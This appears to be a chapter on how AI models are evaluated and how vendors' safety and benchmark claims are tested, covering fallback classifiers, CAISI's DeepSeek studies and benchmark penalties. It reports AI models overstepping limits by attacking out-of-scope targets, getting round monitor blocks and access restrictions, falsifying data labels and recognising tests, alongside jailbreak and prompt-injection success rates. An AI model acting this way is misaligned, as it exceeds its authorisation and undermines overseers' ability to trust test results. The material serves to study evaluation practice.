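The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are taxpayer-funded. Vendors give them early access to models voluntarily, sometimes for only a short time. The UK institute had what Anthropic called a "brief initial testing window" for Claude Fable 5, and made progress in that time towards a general method for defeating the model's safeguards. The public learned this from Anthropic's launch announcement, so Anthropic chose the wording, though it deserves credit for including an unfavourable finding.

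| Access | Example | What the tester can check | The vendor's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Artificial Analysis' mystery shopping | The product that customers get, including refusals | Terms of service |
| Downloaded weights | CAISI's tests of DeepSeek | The model without the vendor's servers or filters | Almost none |
| Early access | METR's tests of GPT-5 | The model before launch, which may still change | Any conditions the tester accepts |
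| Safeguards switched off | Joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI | The model's full ability | The vendor must supply this version |

An evaluator that has signed no agreement can publish what it likes about a commercially available model. If it also wants early access to the next model, it has a reason to avoid offending the vendor. An outsider would need an audit to see what data the vendor trained on or which results it left unpublished, because neither public nor early access reveals these.

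### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 even testers with early access had trouble telling which model they had measured. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with *classifiers*, separate AI systems that screened each request. If a request concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looked like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Testers call this switch a *fallback*.

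Anthropic argued that criminals could use the stronger model for cyberattacks or dangerous biological research. It set the classifiers cautiously so that it could release the model sooner, accepting that they would also catch harmless requests. A small group of security organisations got the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5, but independent testers did not get access to it.

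Anthropic reported fallbacks from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. Benchmarks contain more science than most people's conversations, and Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, but only 2% in GDPval-AA, its test of ordinary professional work. A chart in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, shows a rate of 100% on the programming benchmark ProgramBench. Any ProgramBench score for Fable 5 would therefore partly or wholly measure Opus 4.8.

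The switch was easy to miss because Anthropic's Claude Code recorded it in a separate log entry and left the answer unmarked. Developers who used the API got a refusal unless they had turned on the fallback. Each tester had to decide how to count these cases.

| Tester | How it treated flagged requests | Result for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Counted Opus 4.8's answers | 64.9, first place |
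| Vals AI | Counted Opus 4.8's answers | 75.14% on its index |
| Vals AI | Counted refusals as failures | 74.92% on its index |
| Agents' Last Exam | Scored all tasks together | 22.0% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Separated the tasks that Fable 5 did alone | 22.8% |
| ARC Prize | Declined to test the model | None |

The model's overall score from Vals AI barely changed, but its score on the science test GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank on that test fell from second to 94th. Opus 4.8 had supplied about 40% of the correct answers.

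Some charts showed the combined score of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 under the name "Claude Fable 5", and critics objected that they compared one model with two. That is true, but it overstates the benefit to Anthropic, because Opus 4.8 is the weaker model and probably left the score below what Fable 5 would have got with no classifiers. Customers buy the combination, so a combined score describes the product fairly if the tester names the second model, as Artificial Analysis did, and reports how often it answered. It would badly mislead a biologist, whose requests would nearly all go to Opus 4.8, and Vals AI's two sets of scores are more useful to such a reader.

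Even a careful search of the logs would not have revealed one safeguard. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic planned to weaken the model's answers to requests that seemed aimed at building advanced language models, and wrote in the model's documentation that this "will not be visible to the user". A tester who got a poor answer could not have known whether the model was bad at the task or Anthropic had weakened the answer. Researchers protested, and Anthropic apologised within days (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). It kept the restriction but agreed to show users every fallback.

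Combined scores have since become routine. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 in September with Anthropic's default fallback setting, and older models wrote about 4% of the output.

### How two good testers can disagree

In June, Artificial Analysis put Fable 5 about five points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on its Intelligence Index, while Agents' Last Exam put GPT-5.5 ahead, by 24.0% to 22.0%. The fallbacks explain only part of this disagreement. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, GPT-5.5 still led by 23.8% to 22.8%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The tests also differed, since Agents' Last Exam consists of long tasks for AI agents, while the Intelligence Index then combined ten benchmarks, including exams of scientific and factual knowledge.

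The two best-known commercial indexes also measure different things. Artificial Analysis describes the current version of its index, 5.0, in *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each get a quarter of the weight. Five of the index's nine tests, with 60% of the weight, use private material. Vals AI concentrates on commercially valuable work such as finance and software. Unusual strength in science would therefore raise a model's score more on Artificial Analysis' index than on Vals AI's.

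Weights can reverse a ranking even when nobody disputes the underlying scores. In September, Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions in AA-Omniscience correctly, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate was also higher, at 72.6% against 63.6%. Version 5.0 of the index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucinations (100% minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. With those weights, Fable 5 would earn about 8.4 points (0.10 × 65.4 + 0.05 × 36.4) and Fable 5.1 would earn about 8.1, despite its higher accuracy. The two models were level on Artificial Analysis' own combined score for that benchmark.

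The way results are presented also affects how a model appears to rank. On October 6, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* showed Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 68.90%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 second with 67.04% and GPT-6 Astra third with 63.13%. The list includes only the best model from each vendor. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 also scored higher than Astra, so Astra ranked fifth at best among all models.

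### CAISI and Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. In the first, from September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common *jailbreak* (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models.

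Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI is part of his department, which is supposed to secure American leadership in AI, so CAISI has an interest in the result.

CAISI's summaries can be harsher than its data. In December 2025, it called Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cybersecurity and mathematics. The two models tied on one cybersecurity test, but Kimi scored 50.5 to DeepSeek's 36.7 on the other. Kimi also beat every American model in the comparison on one of the two mathematics tests.

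CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May, is more careful. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results and used DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check that it was running the model correctly, it first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond. Two of its nine benchmarks were held-out sets: the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and PortBench, CAISI's own test of translating programs into other languages.

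| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | +5 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 46% | −14 |
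| PortBench (software, held-out) | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, held-out) | 46% | 63% | −17 |

CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))). CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescaled the abilities so that 200 extra points triple a model's odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and Opus 4.6 got 999, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, Opus should succeed about 75% of the time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the best American models.

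The size of Opus's lead depends partly on how the tests are weighted. CAISI weights its five subjects equally, so the single cybersecurity test counts as much as all three mathematics tests together. Opus leads by 7.7 points under that weighting and by 4.8 points in a simple average of the nine scores.

DeepSeek did worst on the tests it had the least chance to prepare for, which suggests that it tuned the model for public benchmarks. American models did best on PortBench, but only the American government can run that test, so a sceptic could fairly question the result. CAISI could answer this objection by letting outsiders run the test. The objection doesn't explain the equally large gap on ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to ARC Prize. CAISI also ran every model through the same simple agent software, which may suit some models better than others. It acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified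 tend to be lower than other testers'.

CAISI and DeepSeek disagree less than CAISI's summary implies. CAISI wrote that, by DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American ones released about two months earlier. But as the American foreign-policy think tank CFR points out, DeepSeek said in its technical paper that the model was "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind. CAISI's own estimate is eight months.

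CAISI also reports results that favour Chinese vendors. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese models with downloadable weights. However, anyone who runs such a model can get around its safeguards.

In July, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in a simulated attack on a company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best models did so in six and seven. A day later, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) gave Kimi K3 57 points on its general index, four behind the leader, which shows that a model can be far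 behind at hacking while close to the best in general.

The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, which is the right way to compare ability but doesn't show which model would help an attacker most. The public versions of the American models have their safeguards switched on, while Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Kimi may therefore be more useful to a criminal, even though it is less capable at hacking.

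### Contracts that limit testing

In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published speed tests in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle responded with a licence term that barred customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission, and other software companies copied it. Engineers call this a *DeWitt clause*. The database companies Databricks and Snowflake dropped theirs in 2021, during a public quarrel over which was faster. The licences of the commercial programs in the AlphaChip dispute contain similar terms.

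AI vendors can limit testing without such a clause. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to create competing AI systems, and the company told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this is standard in the industry. This restriction poses little risk to a firm that only tests models, but a company that also builds them, as Nvidia does, may need a lawyer to decide how far it can use its test results to improve its own models.

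ARC Prize declined to run its official tests on Fable 5 because of Anthropic's data storage rule. Anthropic announced at launch that it would keep all requests and answers for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it had not previously stored. It wanted the records to detect attacks spread over many requests, and promised not to train on them. But ARC Prize requires vendors to store none of its semi-private questions. Both sides had good reasons, but the public got no score. ARC Prize has since published results for Claude Fable 5.2, so it has presumably found terms it can accept.

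DeepSeek could not have imposed a condition like this on CAISI, because it had released the weights of V4 Pro. CAISI ran them on rented Nvidia chips, so DeepSeek could not store the questions or close the account.

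## Testing claims about safety

A vendor that calls its model safe may mean that the model cannot do a dangerous thing, that it rarely behaves badly, or that its safeguards would prevent harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) calls these inability, alignment and control arguments. Each needs a different kind of test, so even an outside evaluator with full access to the model has to decide which claim to test.

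| Safety claim | What would refute it | How weak testing can make it look true |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do a dangerous thing | One repeatable demonstration that it can, with any harness | A poor harness, too few attempts, or a model that holds back |
| The model rarely behaves badly | A failure rate above the stated limit, in situations like those of real use | Too few trials, easy situations, or a model that recognises the test |
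| The safeguards hold | An attack that works within the effort a real attacker would make | Inexperienced testers, or too little time |

OpenAI cannot make the first claim about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's case for releasing it therefore depends on the other two claims.

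A low score supports the claim that a model can't do something only if the testers tried hard to get a high score. A better harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one ARC-AGI-3 game from zero to nearly full marks. A tester who measures a dangerous ability with a poor harness could therefore wrongly conclude that the model lacks it.

How strong a model's safeguards appear depends on how many attempts testers make. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, tried 1,810 attacks in which a document or web page contained instructions meant to hijack the model. Over 15 attempts per scenario, it estimated a success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27% against the older GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker may need only one success, so a vendor that reports the rate for a single attempt makes its safeguards look stronger than they are.

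Anthropic has reported a good safety result from tests that were too weak. In its documentation for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, it said the model showed more aligned behaviour than other developers' models. In July, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 out-of-scope actions while UK AISI was testing them, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic later reviewed its models' cybersecurity incidents and admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests that target this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Anthropic's comparison with its rivals may still have been right, since OpenAI's model misbehaved too, but a customer could easily have taken it as a stronger assurance than it was.

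### What zero failures can show

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that a tester sees no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the tester sees none, they can rule out, at 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. After 300 trials without a failure, the highest rate not ruled out is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%.

If a model has no failures in *n* independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Thirty trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as about 10%, 300 with about 1%, and 3,000 with about 0.1%. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, a 1% rate means 10,000 failures a day, so a vendor needs far more than 300 trials to show that a serious failure is rare.

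A small test can easily miss a real problem. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra before its release and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) of one simulated research task. If Apollo had stopped after 300 runs, it would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no falsification, in which case OpenAI could truthfully have reported a rate of 0%.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations the claim is about. If a tester runs three scenarios 100 times each, the 300 results provide a good deal of evidence about those scenarios but little about any other.

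### GPT-6 Astra's 0%

In its September 2026 launch announcement, OpenAI stated that GPT-5.6 Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time" and that Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI built the test behind these figures after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which earlier OpenAI models misbehaved while working on very hard hacking problems. The problems came from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which a model must break into a test system and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag.

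OpenAI selected the hardest ExploitGym problems and placed a second flag in the surrounding test infrastructure. This decoy was easier to reach but lay outside the assigned target, so a well-behaved model should leave it alone however often it fails at the real task. Sol made a substantial attack on the decoys in 48% of runs, according to the announcement, and in 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort, according to the system card. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

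The system card's description of the test doesn't give the number of trials, but its percentages imply a minimum number. OpenAI reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other AI agents in 0.2% of cases on this test. One case in fewer than 400 runs would round to 0.3% or more, so there were probably at least 400 runs, perhaps spread over several levels of reasoning effort. Zero failures in 400 independent runs would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.75%.

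Astra is certainly better than Sol on this test. Ten runs would have been enough to show it, because a model with Sol's failure rate would complete ten runs without a failure only about once in 700 tries. Astra's 0% failure rate is much less informative, because the test contained only two planted services. OpenAI acknowledged this on September 9, six days after the launch, by adding a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

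OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on decoys like these, although its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general. Outsiders would find it hard to check the result because they would need OpenAI's modified problems and a version of Astra without its cybersecurity safeguards. The public version refuses to write working exploits.

UK AISI did get early access to Astra and built its own test of a similar failure. The test gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. OpenAI published these results in the system card, along with its own results and Apollo's.

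| Behaviour tested | Who ran the test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking decoys outside the assigned target | OpenAI | 0% | 48% |
| Retrying or getting around an action that a safety monitor had blocked | OpenAI | 0% | 5% |
| Working around a warning or access restriction in office tasks | OpenAI | 19% | 64% |
| Attacking out-of-scope targets, with no mention of the internet | UK AISI | 12% | Not reported |
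| Attacking out-of-scope targets, with the internet ruled out | UK AISI | 0.4% | Not reported |
| Falsifying data labels | Apollo Research | 0.17% | 36% |
| Serious overreach in simulated coding work at OpenAI | OpenAI | 0.063% | 0.135% |

OpenAI's own decoy test assumes that a well-aligned model should recognise some limits without being told. By that standard, the 60 runs where the instructions did not cover what Astra did were failures, though OpenAI could argue that Astra broke no stated rule. The announcement's 0% is accurate for one test, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that Astra never exceeds its authority.

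The last row covers the widest range of situations. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with each model and used another AI model to flag bad behaviour. Astra got 34 flags for serious overreach, such as finding a password and using it without asking permission, and Sol got 73. This halving is less impressive than a fall from 48% to 0%, but the result is more useful to a company that wants to use Astra for ordinary programming.

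### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

A vendor's rivals have the skill to test its safety claims and a motive to find faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. They gave each other access through their APIs and relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, but not GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released.

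OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores on one test of keeping a password secret. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and gave more false answers.

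According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models. Anthropic was more worried about misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It also found some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, in every model except o3.

OpenAI did not contest these findings. It wrote that they broadly matched its own research priorities and that GPT-5 had since improved. It had reservations about comparing the companies' models. Some of its test conversations came from people who had searched for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so Claude could do well on them and still have weaknesses nobody had looked for. The software that graded the answers also made mistakes, and in one jailbreak test, Claude did as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for these mistakes.

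On August 1, before the results of the joint tests came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's use of Claude because OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code ahead of the GPT-5 launch. OpenAI replied that its access was for standard benchmarking and safety work (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the cut-off had nothing to do with the joint tests, and Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini said he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access (TechBriefly, 2025). Still, a vendor that can end a rival's access at any time has some control over whether the rival tests its models again.

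The two companies do not appear to have published a second exercise of this kind, but each tests its rivals' models on its own. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran simulations designed to provoke misbehaviour in its own models and those of five other vendors. In September, OpenAI published results from its internal test of safe computer use, in which Astra caused harm or overstepped in 2.4% of tasks, compared with 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5. To make the comparison fair, OpenAI ran every model in the same generic harness without extra protections, but it also wrote the test, chose the tasks and decided whether to publish. In June, Anthropic had likewise ranked its own new model ahead of other developers' models on tests of its own. In 2025, by contrast, each company had agreed to let its rival choose the tests.

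### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is supposed to show how a model will behave in real use. If the model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, the measured failure rate will be too low. The system card for Astra compares results from such a model to results from a benchmark whose questions have leaked.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Suppose a tester runs 300 trials without a failure, and this suspicion appears in 288 of them. If the model always behaves well when it is suspicious, only the other 12 trials show how it behaves when it isn't. Twelve clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, compared with 1% for the full 300.

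A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and can believe it without acting differently. OpenAI checked whether test awareness affected results in its simulated coding tasks, where Astra expressed such awareness in 9.6% of runs and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had expressed it, Astra still got about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. Expressed awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's advantage. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always express its awareness, so the remaining runs may include some in which the model also recognised the test.

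Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. UK AISI noticed that Astra often considered whether its hacking exercises were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacked outside targets only because it had recognised them as fake, the 60 failures would be much weaker evidence of real-world danger. But other companies' models had attacked real systems after wrongly describing them as simulated, so UK AISI did not dismiss the result and began follow-up experiments.

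Apollo had three days to test Astra. At maximum effort, 50.6% of samples contained text expressing awareness of being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence that Astra was either aligned or misaligned.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. They also measured how well the models could tell a test from real use. UK AISI called the results encouraging but pointed out that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when it was confident of success. A more realistic test would catch such a model only if it also offered a convincing opportunity to sabotage work successfully.

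### The argument that behavioural tests are not enough

Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) that tests that only observe what a model does cannot verify some safety claims. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53. In their reading, these increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, resists the early stages of a loss of control, and has limited power to cause a catastrophe.

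Seth and Sankarapu's main argument, in a paper published in May, is that a model that conceals a hidden objective during every test produces the same record as a model that never had one, so no number of clean results can distinguish the two. They call a safety claim *fragile* if independent parties cannot check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for narrower questions, such as whether a model is biased or has a particular ability.

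The argument is correct for a model that conceals its objective perfectly, but evaluators also have to consider models that conceal it badly. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. A clean test result leaves that chance at 10% if such a model would always conceal the objective, but lowers it to about 2% if the test would expose such a model 80% of the time. The second result would be a good reason to trust the model more, though it wouldn't verify that the model has no hidden objective.

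It is hard to know whether a test for hidden objectives would catch 80% of the models that have them or none. Evaluators can get some idea by testing models that researchers have deliberately trained to have one. Seth and Sankarapu cite a blind exercise of this kind, in which teams with tools for examining a model's internal workings did much better than a team without access to the model's data. However, an objective that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training.

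Seth and Sankarapu also want vendors to give evaluators this internal access. One method they recommend is the *linear probe*, a simple statistical test that looks for a pattern, such as a sign of deception, in the numbers a model computes while it works. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But deception may be rare. If 100 of 100,000 answers were deceptive, such a probe would catch 95 to 99 of them and also flag about 1,000 honest answers, so more than nine in ten flagged answers would be honest. Probes are also trained on examples of deception that researchers already have, so they may miss other kinds.

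A model's internal workings can provide evidence that its behaviour alone doesn't. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's internals indicated that the model was aware it was breaking rules, which makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely. But Anthropic uses such methods before release, and its audits still missed severe misalignment. Seth and Sankarapu concede that these methods are not yet mature enough to verify that a model has no hidden objective. So for now, a vendor that claims its model has none is going beyond its evidence, whichever kind of test it uses.

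### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The Center for AI Safety announced it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The group accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself considers dangerous, of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", and of weakening its safety pledges. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

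Anthropic had answered a similar accusation in September, when a departing researcher said the company was "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported a spokesperson's reply that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company also pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and to its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow development or add safeguards.

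Anyone can check whether Anthropic weakened its pledges by comparing old and new versions of its policy. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the organisers cite the company's decision in February 2026 to drop a commitment to pause development unilaterally. Whether the company did this "quietly", as the statement puts it, depends on what it announced at the time. Lobbying also leaves records, but they can't show whether Anthropic supported a law out of self-interest or because it thought the law would help. It may well have had both reasons.

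Anthropic's claim that its safeguards are "some of the strongest" is partly testable. An evaluator could attack every vendor's products with the same methods and number of attempts, then rank them. But the wording makes the claim hard to refute, because Anthropic could come third or fourth and still defend it.

No such test could settle whether Anthropic is "a safe AI company". The signatories object to Anthropic building a technology it describes as dangerous, and they could still object if Claude had the lowest failure rate on every test. Anthropic's defenders could accept all the facts about the changed pledges and still argue that the world is safer with a cautious company among the leaders. The two sides disagree about what a responsible company should do and what would happen if Anthropic stopped building AI.

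Both sides of a dispute can cite the same careful measurement. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%, so its supporters can cite its rank while its critics cite its score. Neither figure shows how safe Claude is, because the study assessed the companies' written promises, not whether they kept them.

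## Penalties for false claims

A vendor whose claim turns out to be false or unsupported often only has to correct it or stop using it in advertising. Fewer bodies can impose heavier penalties, and doing so usually takes longer. The table lists penalties roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Penalty | Who can impose it | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction or warning note | Benchmark owner or journal | SPEC marked more than 2,600 processor results in 2024 | About seven months for a result from June 2023 |
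| Removal of a result or advertisement | Benchmark owner | MLCommons can order a company to take down a misleading advertisement | Three business days after notice |
| Exclusion | Benchmark owner or contest organiser | ImageNet asked Baidu to stay out for 12 months in 2015 | Eight days after the organisers noticed the problem |
| Fine | Benchmark body (members only) or, under some laws, a government | The TPC fined Oracle in 2009 | 33 days after the advertisement first ran |
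| Order to stop | Regulator or court | The US Federal Trade Commission's order against Workado in 2025 | About four months after the complaint |
| Damages or a settlement payment | Court, or the parties by agreement | Doximity agreed to pay investors $31 million in 2025 | More than two years after the period in dispute |

The order is rough, because a year's exclusion from a leading contest can harm a laboratory more than a small fine. Speed also varies within each row. *Nature*, for instance, took 27 months to put a warning on Google's chip-design paper.

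### Database and processor benchmarks

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) owns a set of database benchmarks. MLPerf relies on rivals to check each other's entries, but a company that wants an official TPC result normally hires a TPC-certified auditor. The company pays the auditor, who therefore has some reason to please it. The TPC reduces this risk by choosing who may audit and by requiring a full public report on each result. Its fair-use rules, as summarised in TPC (2019), allow companies to use its name only with official results, for products that are on sale or will be within six months.

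Oracle broke an earlier version of these rules on August 27, 2009, when it began to advertise that "Sun + Oracle is Faster" than an IBM system with a published TPC result. Oracle promised to reveal its own result on October 14. IBM complained, and the TPC ruled that Oracle had no official result to support the claim. On September 29, the TPC announced a fine and told Oracle to stop the advertisement (*Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation for Violations*, 2009). It penalised Oracle for advertising a result that nobody could yet check, and did not find that Oracle's system was slower than IBM's.

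The TPC fined Oracle $10,000, according to eWeek's *Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad* (2009). The $11,500 reported in iTnews' *Oracle fined $11,500 over misleading ads* is probably the same sum in Australian dollars. The TPC's 2019 rules also cap the fine for one infraction at $10,000, although it can expel a member in the worst case. The TPC's last fine before Oracle's was $5,000, against Microsoft in 2005, according to Slashdot's *Oracle Fined For Benchmark Claims* (2009).

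Fines this small can't deter a company that advertises in *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Economist*. The publicity may have hurt Oracle more. A TPC spokesman said in Silicon UK's *Oracle Fined for Ad Claims* that the council had fined Oracle before, but this was the first case it had considered serious enough to make public.

In February 2024, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which owns a widely used processor benchmark, ruled that Intel's compiler used advance knowledge of one test program and its data to speed up that program in a way that would help few others. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and a better one makes the same chip run faster. SPEC added a note about the ruling to the affected results. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) first put their number at more than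 2,000, and Tom's Hardware later put it at more than 2,600.

The affected program is one of ten in SPEC's integer test, and the overall score is the geometric mean of all ten. If a compiler makes one program 50% faster, the overall score rises by about 4% (1.5 to the power of 1/10). A buyer would struggle to notice that difference, but it could change which of two close rivals ranks higher.

SPEC refused to publish any more results that used the optimisation but kept the old ones "for historical reference", according to the note on SPEC (2023). This was sensible, because deleting them would have made old advertisements harder to check. But the note came too late to help anyone who had already bought a server because of its score.

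### Baidu and ImageNet

A team from the Chinese company Baidu broke the limit on test submissions in ImageNet, then the leading image recognition contest. Each team could send two sets of answers a week to the contest's server, which scored them against hidden labels. Between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015, Baidu's team used at least 30 accounts to send at least 200 sets, according to ImageNet (2015), when the limit for those 24 weeks was about 48. Over five days in March, the team sent more than 40.

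The organisers objected that extra submissions let a team test many similar systems and report the one that scored highest by luck, as on Chatbot Arena. They also objected that the team could use its scores on the hidden labels to choose which research ideas to pursue.

The organisers noticed the extra submissions on May 14. By May 22 they had told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's, and had asked it not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months. The organisers worded this as a request, though news reports described it as a disqualification. They were academics running a contest and had no contract that allowed them to fine a company.

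Baidu's penalty for its own employee was harsher. The team's leader, Ren Wu, had apologised for what he called a mistake. The South China Morning Post reported that Baidu then held an inquiry, found that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and dismissed Wu. Wu told AIwire (2015) that the team "didn't break any rules" and that the accusation of cheating was baseless. His denial is hard to reconcile with the published limit and the number of accounts.

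### Consumer law and substantiation

Benchmark bodies can punish only those who want to use their benchmarks, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against almost any company that deceives customers.

Workado sold a program for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the company had trained or tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing, whereas its customers submitted marketing material. On non-academic text written by AI, the model was right only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025).

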